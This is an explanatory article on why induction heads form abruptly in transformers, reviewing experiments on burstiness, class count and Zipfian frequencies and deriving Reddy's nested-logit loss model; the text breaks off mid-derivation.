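# How training-data statistics cause induction heads to form in transformers

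## What an induction head does, and the data effects to be explained

An induction head is a small circuit that completes repeated patterns inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. When a sequence contains some token A followed by a token B, and A appears again later, the circuit raises the probability that the model gives to B as the next token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described the circuit in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* after analyzing very small models. It is a simple mechanism for in-context learning (ICL), which is predicting from information in the current sequence without changing the model's weights. The alternative is in-weights learning (IWL), where the model stores a pairing in its weights over many training examples and recalls it later.

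A language model learns an induction head during training, often within a short stretch, and on some data it never learns one. Whether the head forms depends heavily on how often items repeat within a training sequence, how many distinct items there are, and how uneven their frequencies are.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often around 50,000 of them. An embedding turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and many models add a second vector that encodes the token's position. Each position in the sequence has its own vector, called the residual stream, which starts as the embedding. Each layer adds its output to this vector. Because layers only add, and the vector has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, an early layer can write information into some dimensions for a later layer to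 read, while the original token stays readable.

Attention moves information between positions. An attention head computes three vectors at each position from the residual stream there: a query, a key and a value. Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, give the standard definition, in which position $i$ scores each visible position $j$ by how well its query lines up with the key at $j$:

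$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{j' \le i} e^{s_{ij'}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j .$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The middle formula, the softmax, turns scores of any size into positive attention weights that sum to one. The head's output is the weighted average of the value vectors. The restriction $j \le i$ means that each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. A layer usually has several heads in parallel, plus a feed-forward block (an MLP) that processes each position separately. Many of the models used to study induction heads are attention-only, meaning they have no MLPs. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the residual stream into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

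Training compares those probabilities with the token that came next. The cross-entropy loss is $-\ln P(\text{correct token})$, measured in nats. A model that gives equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8 nats, and one that gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69. Gradient descent computes the slope of the loss with respect to every weight $w$ and moves each weight a small step downhill, $w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial w$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $\eta$ is the learning rate. When the slopes are close to zero, the weights barely move and the loss curve plateaus.

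### One sequence, step by step

In the sequence "Alan Baker met Carol. Alan", each word is one token and so is the full stop. A reader would guess "Baker" next, even if they had never heard of an Alan Baker. The induction head produces the same prediction with two attention steps.

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and writes that earlier token into the residual stream. The position of "Baker" now also stores "Alan", the position of "met" also stores "Baker", and so on. In the second layer, the induction head forms a query for "Alan" at the final "Alan". It compares this query with the stored previous tokens, not with each position's own token, and the only match is at "Baker".

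| Position | Token | Note from the first layer | Score from the final "Alan" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alan | none | 0 |
| 2 | Baker | Alan | $m$ |
| 3 | met | Baker | 0 |
| 4 | Carol | met | 0 |
| 5 | . | Carol | 0 |
| 6 | Alan | . | 0 |

The head therefore attends to "Baker" and copies the token at that position, not the note. Its output raises the logit of "Baker".

Three numbers describe how well this works. The previous-token strength $p$ measures how sharply the first head attends to the preceding token. The matching strength $m$ is the attention score of a correct match in the second layer. The readout strength $r$ measures how much attending to a token raises that token's logit. If $p$ is large enough that each position records almost only its preceding token, the attention weight on "Baker" is $e^m/(e^m+5)$, and the logit of "Baker" rises by $r$ times that weight. The weight is one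 sixth at $m=0$, which is no better than chance, 0.80 at $m=3$, and 0.97 at $m=5$.

All three are necessary. With $p=0$, the first head spreads its attention evenly over every token it can attend to, so each note becomes a blend of many tokens and "Baker" no longer stands out. With $r=0$, the prediction doesn't change even if the second head finds the right token.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, give some reason to think that three numbers can summarise a network with thousands of weights or more. They studied a simplified two-layer, attention-only transformer on an artificial labelling task. They proved that if the weights start at zero and the data are suitably symmetric, training can move the weights in only 19 independent directions. In their runs, the weights grew large along three of these directions, which correspond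 to $p$, $m$ and $r$. When they froze the other 16 at zero, the circuit formed in much the same way and slightly sooner. They also trained a more conventional two-layer transformer and could identify the circuit in its weight matrices, though with some noise. These results don't guarantee that a large language model can be summarised this simply.

In real text, a token may have appeared several times before with different continuations. If "Alan" had appeared twice, once followed by "Baker" and once by "Clark", both surnames would match and a plain softmax would split attention between them. Yang and colleagues build two variants of the circuit by hand, one that takes the most recent match and one that takes the most frequent continuation.

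### Why copying needs an earlier layer

A single attention layer cannot do this, because a head scores an earlier position using only what that position's residual stream holds, which in the first layer is the token and its position. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) point out in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that the score an induction head needs depends on the token *before* the one it attends to. For example, "Alan Baker met Carol Clark. Alan" and "Alan Clark met Carol Baker. Alan" contain the same tokens, but the first should continue with "Baker" and the second with "Clark". A first-layer head that scores tokens by identity gives "Baker" the same weight in both. Position embeddings would help only if the names always appeared in the same positions.

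One-layer models instead learn a large table of what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, such as "keep … in mind", in which an earlier token and the current one jointly raise the probability of a third. Many of these entries copy the earlier token, but only to places where the general statistics of the language make it plausible. The table has no entry for a surname that appears in the current paragraph but not in the training data.

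Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved this limitation in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. For a one-layer transformer to solve the task on sequences of length $n$, the product of its number of heads, embedding dimension and bits of numerical precision must grow at least in proportion to $n$. A two-layer transformer can solve it with a fixed number of heads, a fixed embedding dimension and precision that grows only like $\log n$.

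The proof uses a communication game. Alice holds a string of $k$ bits, Bob holds an index and wants the bit at that index, and only Alice may send a message. She cannot succeed in general with fewer than $k$ bits. Their inputs can be interleaved into one sequence, with a marker before the bit Bob wants and the same marker at the end, so that an induction head would output that bit. The output of a first-layer head at the end is a ratio of two sums, each of which splits into terms Alice can compute and terms Bob can compute. Alice can therefore send Bob a few rounded numbers per head, and he can finish the calculation. If the transformer were small, her message would be shorter than $k$ bits, which is impossible.

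The theorem limits what any setting of the weights can do. It does not establish whether gradient descent finds the two-layer solution. The first evidence on that question came from language models.

### Sudden formation in language models

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. To detect induction heads, they fed each model the same string of random tokens twice in a row, so that memorised word pairs could not explain the results. They counted a head as an induction head if, on the second pass, it attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time ("prefix matching") and its output raised that token's logit ("copying"). They measured in-context learning separately, as the difference between a model's loss on the 50th token of a text and its loss on the 500th, which shows how much the extra context helps.

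In every model with more than one layer, the gap opened abruptly, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. It was under 0.15 nats before that window and stayed at about 0.4 nats afterwards, with nearly the same value across model sizes. A gap of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability late in a text as it does early on. Induction heads appeared in the same window, as did a visible bump in the loss curve, the only place where the curve stopped flattening out and steepened again. One-layer models showed none of these changes. The timing varies between studies, and *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) puts the range across published measurements at 64 million to 3 billion tokens.

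In the window, the models became much better at predicting the end of "The Dursleys", a phrase that recurs in the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in that passage, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. Olsson and colleagues offer the passage as an anecdote, but a copying circuit should make this mistake.

Coincidence in time does not show that the heads cause the improvement, so the team also intervened. In one experiment they altered the architecture so that each key became a learnable mixture of the current token's key and the previous token's:

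$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(c)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(c))\,k_{j-1},$$

where $c$ is a trainable number and $\sigma$ squashes it to between 0 and 1. This hands the model the previous-token step for free. One-layer models then did develop ICL, and deeper models developed it earlier. In another experiment they deleted individual heads from trained models. In small attention-only models, almost all of the ICL turned out to come from induction heads.

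Olsson and colleagues rate their evidence that induction heads account for most ICL as strong and causal in small attention-only models, medium and causal in small models with MLPs, and medium and correlational in large models. They ran no deletions on their full-scale models, and they had only about 15 training snapshots for large models. A shared cause is also possible, since the window might be when a model first learns to chain layers together, with induction heads as one of several results.

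How in-context learning (ICL) is measured also matters. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, deleted heads from 12 language models and found that accuracy on few-shot tasks (new tasks that a prompt demonstrates with a handful of examples) depends mostly on heads other than induction heads. These other heads encode the task as a whole, although some of them were induction heads earlier in training. This finding narrows what induction heads explain, but the sudden formation of the circuit still needs an explanation.

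Olsson and colleagues trained all their models on the same tokens in the same order, except for some small models trained on a second dataset as a check. Their study therefore provides a good deal of evidence about when the circuit forms on one body of text, but very little about which features of that text cause it to form.

### What in the data favours copying

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, studied how training data affects in-context learning. They trained 12-layer transformers on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. Each training sequence showed eight image-label pairs and then a query image, whose label the model had to predict. Labels stayed fixed throughout training, so when the query's class also appeared among the eight pairs,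 the model could either copy the label from the context or recall it from its weights.

Two tests measured ICL and IWL separately. In the ICL test, the context contained four examples of each of two characters absent from training. The labels 0 and 1 were reassigned each time, so the model had to use the context to answer, and guessing would be right half the time. In the IWL test, the query's class did not appear in the context, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in training, and guessing would be right about 1 time in 1,600.

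**Burstiness** is the tendency of an item to come in clusters. A report about a flood may use "levee" ten times, while the next hundred reports never use it. In Chan and colleagues' bursty sequences, the query's class appeared three times among the eight pairs ($B=3$). One other class also appeared three times, so that the model could not simply name the most common label. The larger the share of bursty sequences, the better the models did at ICL and the worse they did at IWL. In some runs, ICL appeared first and then faded as memorisation caught up.

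**Class count**, $K$, is the number of distinct kinds of item. If all characters are equally frequent, each makes up 1% of the data when there are 100 and is 128 times rarer when there are 12,800. With 90% of sequences bursty, ICL improved and IWL declined as $K$ rose from 100 to 1,600. ICL improved again at 12,800, a number the team reached by rotating and mirroring the characters. This last increase is a little less clean, because some characters look the same after a rotation or reflection and so have several labels. ICL needed both burstiness and a large class count.

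**Within-class variation** is how much the members of a class differ. For example, the letter "a" varies a lot across twenty people's handwriting but not at all within a single font file. The team compared classes made up of one fixed image, the same image with random pixel noise, and the full set of 20 drawings. More variation tended to produce more ICL, which surprised them because variation makes the task harder. They think variation hinders memorising more than copying. Giving each class several possible labels, but only one within any sequence, also favoured ICL.

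In all of these experiments the classes were equally frequent overall, and no model kept both abilities. A single model could keep both when the class frequencies were **Zipfian**, meaning that the class of rank $x$ appears with probability proportional to $1/x^{a}$, where the exponent $a$ sets the skew. At $a=0$ all classes are equally common. At $a=1$ the top class is twice as common as the second and ten times as common as the tenth; with 12,800 classes, the ten most common make up about 29% of the draws and thousands of others hardly ever occur. At $a=3$ the top three classes make up 97%. Chan and colleagues found strong ICL and no IWL at $a=0$, and less ICL as the skew increased. Near $a=1$, which is roughly the exponent of word frequencies in natural language, the same model copied labels for unfamiliar characters and remembered the labels of the ten most common classes. The rare classes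 were not memorised at any exponent. Chan and colleagues caution that the best exponent may shift with the training regime.

The two behavioural tests show which strategy a model used, but not whether an induction head did the copying. That is easier to check in a two-layer network small enough to analyse. Architecture also matters, since recurrent networks of matching size never scored above chance on the ICL test when trained on the same kind of data.

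The language-model observations and the Omniglot experiments leave three questions. Why does the circuit form abruptly, when gradient descent changes the weights only in small steps? Why do clusters, many classes, variable examples and skewed frequencies make a model more likely to learn copying, when memorising the fixed labels would also reduce its training loss? Which data, such as ordinary text with too little repetition, cause the circuit's formation to stall or fail?

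## A two-layer network that reproduces the data effects

Chan and colleagues found the data effects in 12-layer models that read images of handwriting, so it is hard to say which parts of the models did the copying. Reddy (2024), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, replaced the images with random vectors and the 12 layers with two, each with a single attention head. The same properties of the data still favoured copying. The network was small enough that Reddy could also watch an induction head's attention pattern appear during training and check whether a hand-built version of the circuit responded to the data in the same way.

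### The task and the network

Each training sequence has $N=8$ item-label pairs followed by a query item, 17 tokens in all, and the network must give the query's label. Every item belongs to one of $K$ classes. A class is a random vector $\mu$ with 63 coordinates, scaled so that its length is about 1, and any two class vectors are nearly perpendicular. An item is a noisy copy of its class vector:

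$$x = \frac{\mu + \varepsilon\,\eta}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}},$$

where $\eta$ is a new noise vector for each item and $\varepsilon$ sets the within-class variation. Two items of the same class have a dot product of about $1/(1+\varepsilon^2)$, which is 0.99 at the usual setting of $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 0.5 at $\varepsilon=1$.

Each class keeps one of $L=32$ labels throughout training, and the labels are also random vectors. With 1,024 classes, each label covers 32 classes on average, so memorising means sorting about a thousand random vectors into 32 groups. At $B=1$ the eight items come from eight different classes, and at $B=4$ from two classes with four items each. The query belongs to one of the classes in the context. All the labels in a context appear equally often, so counting them doesn't help. As in the Omniglot task, either copying or memorising can bring the loss to zero.

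Each token's vector has another 65 coordinates that mark its position, and each sequence starts at a random position. Attending to the previous token is therefore useful in every sequence, while attending to a fixed position is not.

After the two attention layers, a three-layer MLP classifier takes the query's final vector and gives a probability for each of the 32 labels. With fewer layers, the network could not memorise perfectly, so a preference for copying would have been unsurprising. Reddy trained the network with plain stochastic gradient descent, in batches of 128 sequences, and repeated every experiment with six random seeds.

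The tests for IWL and ICL work much as they did in the Omniglot experiments. For IWL, the query and the context items come independently from the training classes, and with 1,024 classes the query's class appears in the context less than 1% of the time. For ICL, all the items come from new classes, with labels drawn at random from the usual 32. In Reddy's second ICL test, the classes are familiar but their labels in the context have changed. The correct answer is the new label, so a network that relies on memorized labels gets it wrong.

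### How the data changed the outcome

Reddy started with 1,024 equally common classes, $B=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, then varied one property at a time. Raising $K$, $B$ or $\varepsilon$ increased ICL and reduced IWL. The effect of $\varepsilon$ had surprised Chan and colleagues. It also appears with simple Gaussian noise, so it doesn't depend on anything peculiar to handwriting. At a Zipf exponent of 1, the network kept both abilities, as the 12-layer models had, and again memorised only the common classes.

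Reddy proposes that these effects come from a difference in speed. The network learns both solutions at once, and learning nearly stops once either has removed most of the loss. More classes and more variation slow down memorising, while more repeats speed up copying because the context holds more examples of it. In Zipfian data, the network sees the common classes often enough to memorise them early. The many rare classes still contribute loss, which copying removes. If the exponent is well above 1, the rare classes are too rare to contribute much loss, so they barely push the weights towards copying. If it is below 1, the network copies only if $K$ is large enough to make memorising slow.

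These experiments compare accuracies and don't measure the two speeds, so they are consistent with this explanation but don't test it directly. Nguyen and Reddy (2024) later developed the explanation into a quantitative theory of class count in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*.

Two results count against the simplest rival explanation, that the network copies because it lacks the capacity to memorise more. When contexts were entirely random, which made copying almost useless, the same network memorised all the classes perfectly. Reddy also trained it on a mixture of sequences with random contexts and sequences containing only new classes with random labels. Reaching zero loss on that mixture requires both memorising and copying, and the network learned to do both.

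Copying was much more fragile without the new-class sequences. Whenever fewer than 100% of the sequences were bursty, so that some had random contexts, the network ended up memorising. The paper's explanation is that copying alone is then no longer a global minimum of the loss. Suppose that 10% of the sequences have random contexts. A network that can only copy has to guess on nearly all of these, with a loss of at least $\ln 32 = 3.47$ nats each, or about 0.35 nats averaged over all the data. A network that has memorised every class has zero loss.

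This argument explains why memorising has to appear eventually, but not why copying doesn't appear first and remain alongside it. Chan and colleagues did get strong ICL with 90% of sequences bursty. Each of their classes had its own label and their images varied more, which may have slowed memorising enough for copying to appear first, but neither team tested this. The paper's preprint, Reddy (2023), describes the result as "not shown", so there are no learning curves to compare with those of Chan and colleagues.

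### What happens before the jump

To study the copying itself, Reddy made every ordinary sequence bursty and added many sequences of new classes with random labels, which the network can solve only by copying. In one run, the added sequences made up 80% of the data, with $K=256$ and $B=1$. They made the network learn to copy quickly and reliably, which allowed more experiments. They also meant that the evidence about mechanism came from data that favor copying more than the data in the earlier comparisons did.

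In these runs, ICL accuracy rose slowly and then jumped to nearly 100%. Before the jump, tokens in the first layer spread their attention evenly, and the query's attention in the second layer had no clear pattern. Afterwards, each token in the first layer attended to the one before it and the query in the second layer attended to the correct label, which is the attention pattern of an induction head. The one difference from the "Alan Baker" example is that the token to copy is always a label.

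Four progress measures, each an average over 1,000 test sequences, show the order of events.

| Progress measure | What it tracks | When it rises |
|---|---|---|
| Context-label accuracy | Probability that the network's answer is one of the labels in the context | Slow phase |
| Total label attention | Query's attention to all eight labels together, second layer | Slow phase |
| Previous-token attention | Each token's attention to the one before it, first layer | At the jump |
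| Correct-label attention | Query's attention to the correct label, second layer | At the jump |

In the slow phase, the network learns to guess among the eight labels in the context. It can't yet tell which is right, but ruling out the other 24 raises its accuracy from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8 and lowers its loss from 3.47 to 2.08 nats. When Reddy lined up the six runs at the moment each reached 50% accuracy, all four measures followed nearly the same course in every run.

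The ICL test that Chan and colleagues used would have hidden this phase, because it compared the model's scores for only the two labels in the context. A model that had learned only to rule out labels outside the context would still have scored at chance.

### Reducing the circuit to two numbers

The order of events leaves open whether the slow phase helps to produce the circuit or just happens to come first. Reddy considered three possibilities:

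- Guessing among the context labels leads the query to attend to labels, and that attention leads to the circuit.
- Attention to labels leads to the circuit, whether or not the network has learned to guess.
- Guessing leads to the circuit directly, without any extra attention to labels.

Testing them requires removing one ingredient while leaving the rest unchanged, which is difficult in the full network because its two attention layers have about 98,000 weights in total. The replacement model is built to perform an induction head's steps and has three adjustable numbers in its attention layers.

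Let $x_j$ be the content of token $j$, whether item or label, and let $[\,\cdot\,]$ equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The first layer writes a note $n_i$ at each position $i$:

$$n_i = \sum_{j\le i} a^{(1)}_{ij}\,x_j, \qquad a^{(1)}_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,p\,[j=i-1]}}{\sum_{k\le i} e^{\,p\,[k=i-1]}} .$$

The note is separate from the token's own content, which stays unchanged. In the second layer, the query $q$ compares its content with every note and collects an output $o$:

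$$o = \sum_{j\le q} a^{(2)}_{qj}\,x_j, \qquad a^{(2)}_{qj} = \frac{e^{\,m\,(n_j\cdot x_q)\,+\,b\,[j\text{ is a label}]}}{\sum_{k\le q} e^{\,m\,(n_k\cdot x_q)\,+\,b\,[k\text{ is a label}]}} .$$

Here $p$ is the previous-token strength, $m$ is the matching strength, and $b$ is a preference for labels in general, whether right or wrong. The classifier receives $x_q$ and $o$ side by side, so it can memorise from $x_q$ or read a copied label from $o$. The model has no separate parameter for the readout strength $r$ because the classifier performs the readout.

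The matching strength has little effect until each label's note comes mostly from the item before it. Suppose the correct label is the last of the eight, $m=5$ and $b=0$, and unrelated vectors are exactly perpendicular. With $p=0$, only one sixteenth of that label's note comes from the item before it, and the query gives the label about 7% of its attention, compared with 6% if attention were spread evenly. With $p=5$, 91% of the note comes from that item, and the label gets about 85% of the attention.

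Reddy trained the three numbers together with the classifier, on the same data and in the same way as the full network. The progress measures followed much the same course, including the jump, but the jump came earlier, so the slow phase was shorter.

### Testing the three explanations

The first experiment fixed $b$ at zero, so the query could no longer attend more to labels as a group than to items. Previous-token attention and correct-label attention developed as before, and the jump remained. This rules out both explanations that rely on extra attention to labels, at least in the reduced model. The network can still guess without that attention, because if the query attends evenly to all 17 tokens, the average it collects contains all eight context labels, and the classifier can learn to detect them.

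The other experiment removed the benefit of guessing among the context labels. With $L=N=8$ and $B=1$, every context contains all the labels exactly once, so knowing which labels are present doesn't help predict the answer. A network that guesses among them is right 1 time in 8, the same as one that has learned nothing. Only two of the six seeds reached the ICL solution, while the other four slowly settled into a worse one. Reddy attributes the split to a saddle point in the loss, a flat spot from which some directions lead to the ICL solution and others to the worse one.

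The count of two in six appears to come from the reduced model, but the full network behaved similarly. Reddy tried several combinations of $L$ and $N$, with six seeds each, and the full network reliably learned to copy when $L$ was larger than $N$ but not when they were equal. The failures therefore don't seem to come simply from having fewer labels. Guessing among the context labels makes the circuit form much more reliably, although the circuit formed without it in two seeds.

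Nguyen and Reddy found a parallel in a one-layer network with two possible labels and 100 item-label pairs in each context. When label counts varied at random, the more common label in a context was slightly more likely to be the right answer, so even indiscriminate copying reduced the loss a little. When they gave every context exactly 50 of each label, many more runs failed to learn ICL. Their network receives each item and its label as a single token, so it needs no previous-token head. The result concerns how the network starts to use context labels, not how it links each label to its item.

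However, guessing does not always lead to copying. In *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2024) trained transformers and two kinds of attention-free network on a version of the same task. When every sequence used new classes, so that memorising was impossible, all of the networks got stuck at guessing once the context held 16 or more pairs. With a large but fixed set of classes, they got past guessing at the same context length. Tong and Pehlevan have no explanation for this difference, but suggest that a fixed set of classes may act as a kind of curriculum.

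### Why the match counts as evidence, and how far

With $b$ fixed at zero, the attention layers have only two adjustable parameters, both in the induction head. Reddy repeated the comparisons of class count, burstiness, within-class variation and Zipf exponent with this model and found the same pattern of ICL and IWL as in the full network. The model's attention layers can do nothing but implement an induction head, so an induction head and a classifier that can memorise are enough to produce the data effects.

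An induction head is enough to produce these data effects, but other mechanisms can produce them too. Tong and Pehlevan found the same effects in plain MLPs, which take the whole sequence as one long vector and have no attention heads. These networks also switched from memorising to ICL as $K$ rose, though at a somewhat larger $K$ than the transformers, and more burstiness helped them too. With two labels in the context, their loss paused at 0.69 nats, the value for guessing between the two, before falling towards zero. So neither the data effects nor the guessing phase is enough to identify an induction head. For the full transformer, the more specific evidence is that the circuit's two attention patterns appear together exactly when accuracy jumps. Blocking one of those patterns in the full network during training would be a more direct test.

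### Limits of the small network

All of these results come from one small network design, with one head per layer, trained on synthetic vectors that are almost perfectly distinguishable. A larger model might copy in some other way. Reddy also points out that many language models use weight tying, in which the same matrix turns tokens into vectors at the input and vectors into token scores at the output. With tied weights, a vector copied from the context raises the score of its own token from the start of training. The small network has to learn this correspondence during its slow phase, so a language model with tied weights may not need that phase.

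ICL also didn't fade with longer training, although it did in some of the runs by Chan and colleagues. Reddy suggests that it may fade in larger networks because they slowly memorise their training data. Size can't be the whole explanation, though. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-layer, attention-only transformer in which ICL appeared and then vanished. The transformer had eight heads per layer and was trained on 12,800 classes of handwritten characters. ICL gave way to a hybrid strategy, in which the network recalled the query's label from its weights but could give it only if that label also appeared somewhere in the context.

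Two later findings suggest why the smaller, two-layer network kept its ICL. When Singh and colleagues made the matching image in the context identical to the query image, ICL lasted. In the two-layer network's data at $\varepsilon=0.1$, items of the same class are also nearly identical, so copying has little disadvantage compared with recalling a fixed label. Nguyen and Reddy made ICL fade in their one-layer network by penalising large weights more strongly in the attention head than in the MLP that memorises. The two-layer network had no such difference in penalties. Nobody has yet tested which of these differences accounts for its stability.

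## The nested-logit model of the sudden drop in loss

The two-parameter model shows that an induction head and a classifier are enough to produce a sudden jump in accuracy, but it doesn't explain why the jump is sudden. To find out, Reddy simplified the model further, replacing the three-layer classifier with a single softmax layer and removing the network's ability to memorise. This reduced the loss to a formula short enough to differentiate by hand, with three variables: the previous-token strength $p$, the matching strength $m$ and the readout strength $r$.

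### Building the formula

The task is the same as before, with $N$ item-label pairs, a query item and $L$ possible labels. Each item in the context comes from a different class ($B=1$) and has a different label.

In the first layer, the correct label should store the item before it. The share of its note that comes from that item is

$$a = \frac{e^p}{e^p+N}.$$

Reddy uses $N$ in the denominator as the average number of other tokens competing for a label's attention. The actual number ranges from 1 for the first label to $2N-1$ for the last.

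In the second layer, the query gives the correct label a score of $y = m\,a$ and each of the other $2N$ tokens a score of zero. The correct label therefore receives a share $e^y/(e^y+2N)$ of the attention, and each of the others receives $1/(e^y+2N)$.

The classifier compares the head's output with one vector for each possible label. Let $s$ be the dot product of a label's classifier vector with that label's own vector, and let $s_0$ be the dot product of the same classifier vector with any other label's vector. The readout strength is the difference, $r = s - s_0$. Reddy assumes that $r$ is the same for all labels and ignores the item vectors that also enter the head's output.

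Under these assumptions, the correct label's logit exceeds that of a wrong label in the context by $z$, and that of a label outside the context by $z'$:

$$z = r\,\frac{e^y-1}{e^y+2N}, \qquad z' = r\,\frac{e^y}{e^y+2N}, \qquad y = m\,\frac{e^p}{e^p+N}.$$

The $-1$ in $z$ is there because a wrong label in the context also gets a little attention. There are $N-1$ such labels and $L-N$ labels outside the context, so the cross-entropy loss is

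$$\mathcal{L} = \ln\!\left(1 + (N-1)e^{-z} + (L-N)e^{-z'}\right).$$

The logits are nested because each one helps determine the next. The first-layer logit $p$ sets the share $a$, which scales the second-layer logit $y$. Then $y$ sets the attention weight that scales $z$ and $z'$, the logit differences in the final softmax. If any of the three steps is missing, the other two have little effect, as these values for $L=32$ and $N=8$ show.

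| $r$ | $m$ | $p$ | Attention to the correct label | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 6% | 3.47 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 88% | 3.47 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 6% | 3.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 10% | 3.06 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 88% | 0.33 |

### Why the readout moves first

Gradient descent moves each number at a rate set by the slope of the loss. Let $P_{\text{in}}$ be the total probability that the model gives to wrong labels in the context, and $P_{\text{out}}$ the total for labels outside it. Differentiating the formula gives

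$$-\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial r} = \frac{(e^y-1)P_{\text{in}} + e^y P_{\text{out}}}{e^y+2N},$$

$$-\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial m} = r\,a\,G, \qquad -\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial p} = r\,m\,a(1-a)\,G,$$

$$\text{where}\quad G = \frac{e^y\left[(2N+1)P_{\text{in}} + 2N P_{\text{out}}\right]}{(e^y+2N)^2}.$$

The slope for $m$ contains $r$ as a factor, because finding the right label doesn't help a model that can't read it out. The slope for $p$ contains both $r$ and $m$, because better notes don't help until the second layer uses them. When all three numbers start at zero, only $r$ has a slope:

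$$-\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial r}\bigg|_{0} = \frac{L-N}{L(2N+1)}.$$

With $L=32$ and $N=8$, the slope is $24/544$, or about 0.044. It is small because each label gets only one seventeenth of the evenly spread attention. In this slow phase, the classifier learns to favour the eight context labels and the loss starts to fall from $\ln 32 = 3.47$.

Once $r$ is positive, $m$ starts to grow, followed by $p$. Early in training, $r$ grows roughly in proportion to time $t$, $m$ to $t^2$ and $p$ to $t^4$. Muşat and colleagues have since proved that in a closely related model the three numbers emerge in the same order, with readout first, then matching, then previous-token attention.

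### The cliff

If $m$ and $p$ stayed at zero, the loss would level off at $\ln 8 = 2.08$, the value for guessing among the labels in the context. As they grow, the loss drops off what Reddy calls a cliff. Increasing either one makes the loss fall more steeply as the other grows, and the exponentials strengthen this feedback. At first, raising $y$ by one gives the correct label only about 9 more percentage points of attention. Near $y = \ln 16 = 2.8$, where that label has half the attention, the same increase adds more than 20 percentage points.

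The loss drops sharply when gradient descent is run numerically on Reddy's formula, with $r$, $m$ and $p$ all starting at zero and sharing the same learning rate. (This calculation is not in the paper.) Training time here is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. After 90 units, $r$ is about 4, $m$ about 1.5 and $p$ just under 1, and the loss has fallen only from 3.47 to about 3.2. Within the next ten units it falls below 1, although the data and the learning rate stay the same.

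In this calculation the loss passes through 2.08 on the way down without settling there. Without a contribution from $m$ and $p$, $r$ would have to reach about 50 to bring the loss within 0.15 nats of that level, and the sudden drop comes long before then. Small transformers can settle at the equivalent level. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained two-layer, attention-only transformers on sequences with two labelled characters and five possible labels. The loss stayed near $\ln 2 = 0.69$, with accuracy at about 50%, before it dropped. The formula would behave more like this if $r$ were learned much faster than $m$ and $p$. The formula explains the order of learning and the sudden drop better than the height of the plateau.

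### Is the softmax to blame?

Hoffmann, Schrodi and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka-Moments in Transformers*, found similar jumps in a visual task that involves no copying. Each image contained two handwritten digits and two pictures of clothing. If the digits matched, the network had to classify the clothing at the top right, and otherwise the clothing at the bottom left. The training loss depended only on the final answer. The transformers first learned to classify clothing, but picked one of the two pictures at random. Many did not improve further for more than a hundred epochs (passes through the training data), then suddenly learned to use the digits. As in Reddy's formula, they learned to read out an answer before they learned where to look for it.

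The team traced the delay to the softmax in the attention layers. When a head spreads its attention almost evenly over many tokens, a small change in one score hardly alters the head's output, so the query and key weights receive small gradients. In the first layer, these gradients were roughly three to ten times smaller than those on the value weights. They then tried NormSoftmax, an existing method that magnifies differences between attention scores when the scores are too similar.

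| Network | Runs that learned the whole task | Average epoch of the jump |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 7 of 10 | 207 |
| Transformer with rescaled gradients | 10 of 10 | 119 |
| Transformer with NormSoftmax | 10 of 10 | 28 |
| Convolutional network | 10 of 10 | 3 |

The averages include only successful runs. In a harder version of the task, where the digits and clothing could swap places, rescaling the gradients failed in all four runs, while NormSoftmax succeeded in three of four. NormSoftmax also improved ICL in a GPT-2-style model trained on Omniglot sequences, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to this artificial task.

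Reddy's slopes contain the same effect, so the two explanations partly overlap. At the start, $a(1-a)$ is about 0.10 and $G$ about 0.05, both small because attention is nearly even. But the slopes for $m$ and $p$ also contain $r$, and no change to the softmax can make them positive while $r$ is zero.

Later work shows that plateaus don't require a softmax. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a list. They used linear attention, which has no softmax, and the loss still stalled and then dropped. During the plateau, attention was already moving towards the right positions. When they supplied the attention weights and embeddings from a trained model and retrained the rest, the plateau disappeared. Supplying a trained MLP instead made little difference. Singh and colleagues got a plateau and a sudden drop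 from an even simpler model, in which training had to match a product of three vectors. Multiplying learned quantities together is enough to cause a delay, and a softmax can make it longer.

### When the context contains every label

The first push on $r$ comes from ruling out labels that aren't in the context. If $L=N$ there are none, so the initial slope is zero and the loss becomes $\ln(1+(N-1)e^{-z})$. Close to the origin, this is approximately

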